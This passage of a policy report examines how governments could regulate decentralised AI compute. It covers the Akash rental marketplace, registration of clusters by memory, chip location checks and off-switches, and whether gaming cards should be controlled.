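| Overclock Labs, through its website | Yes, for people who use the website | Yes, on the website | Yes, for card payments |
| Software maintainers | Only by adding checks to a new version that others adopt | No | Only through a new version |
| Holders of AKT, the network's token | No | Only by voting to change the rules | Only by voting to change the rules |
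| Machine owners | Yes, though by default they see little more than an account address | Yes | Yes, by ending the rental |
| Validators | No | Only if enough of them block the customer's requests | Only if enough of them act together |
| Token exchanges | Yes, and most large ones already do | No | They can refuse to sell tokens, but cannot see which job the tokens pay for |

Overclock Labs is the easiest part of the Akash network to regulate, but a determined customer could avoid its website. The machine owners have the most direct control over jobs. They could demand identification before accepting a job, and they can switch off a machine regardless of what the blockchain records. Akash's founder, Greg Osuri, said in 2025 that the network planned to move to a different blockchain. Its validators might then also serve many unrelated projects, which would make them a less suitable target for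 regulation.

Unlike the records of ordinary cloud companies, the public blockchain lists rentals from every owner in one place. An investigator could therefore add up what each account has rented, but a customer can still divide rentals among many accounts.

The November rule would also be hard to apply to a marketplace like Akash. Suppose a Chinese company rents 50 H100s from each of 20 owners in Japan. Together the chips have a TPP of 15.8 million, which is over the limit, but each site has only 792,000. The rule counts "linked data centers" together if they are networked to share resources, balance workloads and copy data as a unified whole. Twenty sites that only share a marketplace probably do not fit this description. They might if the customer trains one model across all of them, but the owners would not necessarily know about each other or where the customer has its headquarters.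 Without that knowledge, they would not need a licence.

### How far the control test carries over

Crypto law's control test works well for individual machines. A smart contract can run with nobody in control, but every job on Akash runs on a machine whose owner can stop it. Overclock Labs has similar control over accounts on its own website. A programmer who only publishes Akash's code has neither kind of control, so they would have no duties under the test.

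A test based on control works less well for a training run spread across many owners. If 100 people each control one machine without knowing what the others are doing, a court could find that nobody controls the run as a whole. It would make more sense to place the main duty on whoever organises the run, chooses the training text or decides which changes to accept, even if that person owns no machines.

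The control test also does not cover the companies with the most influence over the supply of machines. Nvidia and the resellers of its chips do not control Akash or any model trained there, but they can decide whether to sell a buyer 1,000 more chips. Export law covers them because they supply a scarce product, whether or not they control what customers do with it.

Because chips are scarce, partial compliance is also more useful here than it is against a mixer. A money launderer needs only one willing block builder to get a transaction through, whereas a training run needs many chips for a long time. If the owners of 90 per cent of the available chips refuse the job, a run planned for 100 days on all of them would take about 1,000 days on the rest, and the model would probably be obsolete by then. This advantage disappears once the model is trained, because one owner with a suitable server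 can run it for a customer.

### Registering clusters and finding hidden ones

Rahman considers how a government could find a developer that secretly spreads a training run over many small sites. A proposed treaty would require registration of any *cluster*, or group of connected chips, with more computing power than 16 H100s. Rahman found that a developer could evade this limit by choosing chips with a lot of memory. Fifty of Nvidia's older A100s have slightly less computing power than 16 H100s, but they have 4,000 gigabytes of fast memory, compared with 1,280. More memory allows each site to train a larger model, which reduces the efficiency lost by splitting the run across sites.

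Rahman therefore recommends registering any cluster that is faster than 16 H100s or has more than 1,280 gigabytes of fast memory. The largest model that fits on one unregistered site would shrink from about 240 billion weights to 91 billion. An evader would need about five times as many sites to train an equally good model, and the cost of reaching 10^25 operations would rise by about half. A large company could still afford this, since Rahman puts the original cost at $31 million, but more sites would mean more staff, more purchases and more chances of discovery.

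The report rates the main countermeasures as follows:

| Measure | Effect on private groups | Effect on states | Burden on everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on internet speed | High | Low | Extreme |
| Monitoring internet traffic | Very low | Very low | Medium |
| A chip register with location checks | High | Medium | Low |
| Whistleblower programmes | High | Low | Very low |
| Registration by memory | Medium | Medium | Low |
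| Inspections at short notice | Medium | Medium | Low |

These ratings are Rahman's judgements, since nobody has tried the measures against a hidden training run. The low rating for traffic monitoring is convincing because most internet traffic is encrypted and each site would need under 40 megabits a second, while an average American connection can download at 310 and upload at 57.

Whistleblower programmes could start immediately because they need no new hardware. Rahman bases the proposal on the American financial regulator's programme, which pays informants 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties that result from their information and protects them from retaliation. The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which the Senate has passed, would use the same approach for illegal chip exports, and Rahman wants to extend it to unauthorised training runs. Auditors could also look for purchases that a company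 has split up to avoid attention, just as banks look for suspicious payments.

Registration may be more burdensome than Rahman suggests. Rahman says the memory limit would spare ordinary eight-chip servers. This is true of servers with 640 gigabytes, but a server with eight of Nvidia's newer B200 chips has about 1,440 gigabytes and the speed of 18 H100s, so it exceeds both limits. Many universities and start-ups would have to register even one such server. Registration might still be tolerable if it took ten minutes and the government kept the register confidential.

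All the participants in Covenant-72B would have had to register, because each needed at least eight B200s. The authorities could have found that public run without a register, but they could have used one to identify whom to contact if they wanted the run to stop. No American law currently requires this registration, and even if one did, owners in countries without such a law could still take part.

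### Chips that report on themselves

Ansari sorts 20 possible ways of governing AI hardware by how close they are to use. The better-developed ones mostly depend on cooperative companies, so they would not all work on machines with independent owners:

| Readiness in April 2026 | Examples | Use on a decentralised network |
|---|---|---|
| Usable now | Billing records, power readings, inspections, closing accounts | Limited, because each owner sees only part of the work |
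| Near-term | Identity checks, a chip register, location checks by software | Possible for owners of data-centre chips |
| Needs research | Counting operations on the chip, off-switches, remote disabling | Potentially strong, but only on new chips |
| Speculative | Training that starts only after several governments approve it cryptographically | None for the foreseeable future |

Software can check a chip's location by measuring how fast it answers. A trusted server sends the chip a puzzle that can be solved only with that chip's secret key, and times the reply. If a server in Singapore gets the answer within 10 milliseconds, the signal took at most 5 milliseconds each way. Light travels 1,500 kilometres in that time, so the chip cannot be in mainland China. The owner can delay an answer to make the chip seem further away, but cannot make it seem closer without extracting the key or otherwise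 breaking the chip's security. Ansari cites an estimate that a network of several dozen servers would cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain over several years.

Location checks are a practical answer to smuggling, and the Chip Security Act is right to focus on them. They would not prevent remote rental, however, because a chip in Malaysia would pass the check even if the customer renting it were in Beijing.

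Off-switches would be more powerful. In one design, a chip slows to 1 per cent of its normal speed unless it regularly receives cryptographic permission. But Ansari cites estimates that on-chip controls would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become common. Counting from April 2026, they would become common in late 2031 at the earliest, and perhaps not until 2034. Older chips would still lack them.

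Another problem is that an owner with physical possession of the machine has time to attack its security. Ansari does not think a chip has to withstand every attack. Making evasion cost more than compliance would deter most companies, and governments could rely on inspections to find evidence of tampering.

The political objection is harder to answer. Remote disabling would let one country, in practice the United States, switch off foreigners' computers. The order that cut off Fable 5 in June 2026 gives foreign buyers good reason to fear this. Some researchers propose requiring several governments to agree first, but nobody has worked out such a system in detail.

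### Data-centre chips and gaming cards

Milton Mueller, a scholar of internet governance, argues that AI computing is "just distributed computing", so governing it as a general capability would require controlling all distributed computing. Ansari calls this the strongest sceptical position and says supporters of hardware controls must answer it.

For now, governments can regulate the owners of large AI computing clusters without supervising home computers. Few companies make advanced AI chips, the chips are expensive, and large numbers of them are housed in buildings that use a great deal of power. President Biden's 2023 executive order required reports only on clusters capable of 10^20 operations a second, or about 100,000 H100s.

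Mueller's argument gets stronger as training becomes more efficient. Suppose a dangerous ability now takes a cluster of 10,000 H100s to produce in a reasonable time. If training becomes three times more efficient each year, the rate Rahman uses, about 1,100 H100s would be enough in two years and about 120 in four. Lowering the threshold to match would extend the rule from a few large companies to ordinary laboratories. Regulators should therefore treat hardware controls as a way to gain time, and should not keep lowering the threshold automatically.

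Gaming cards already raise Mueller's problem. Manufacturers sell tens of millions of them a year, mostly to people who want to play games. Export law restricts some of the fastest cards. In 2023 it covered Nvidia's RTX 4090, and Nvidia made a slower version for China. But tracking every card after its sale is much harder than restricting a manufacturer's shipments. A register of owners would list a huge number of innocent people and their addresses, and second-hand sales would soon make it inaccurate.

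A register of consumer graphics cards would probably bring little benefit, because one card can train only a small model and a volunteer training run might need millions of cards to match a leading model. Kryś and colleagues noted that nobody had precisely estimated how much computing power consumer cards could contribute, and left that for later research. Supporters of regulating these cards should first show that a network of them could train a dangerous model that people cannot already download, and that a register would prevent this.

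A narrower rule could cover large collections of gaming cards in one place. Matching 16 H100s takes dozens of the best gaming cards, so a threshold based on combined speed would cover a warehouse full of them but not someone with two at home. The warehouse owner could reasonably register and check large customers, as the owner of a small data centre would.
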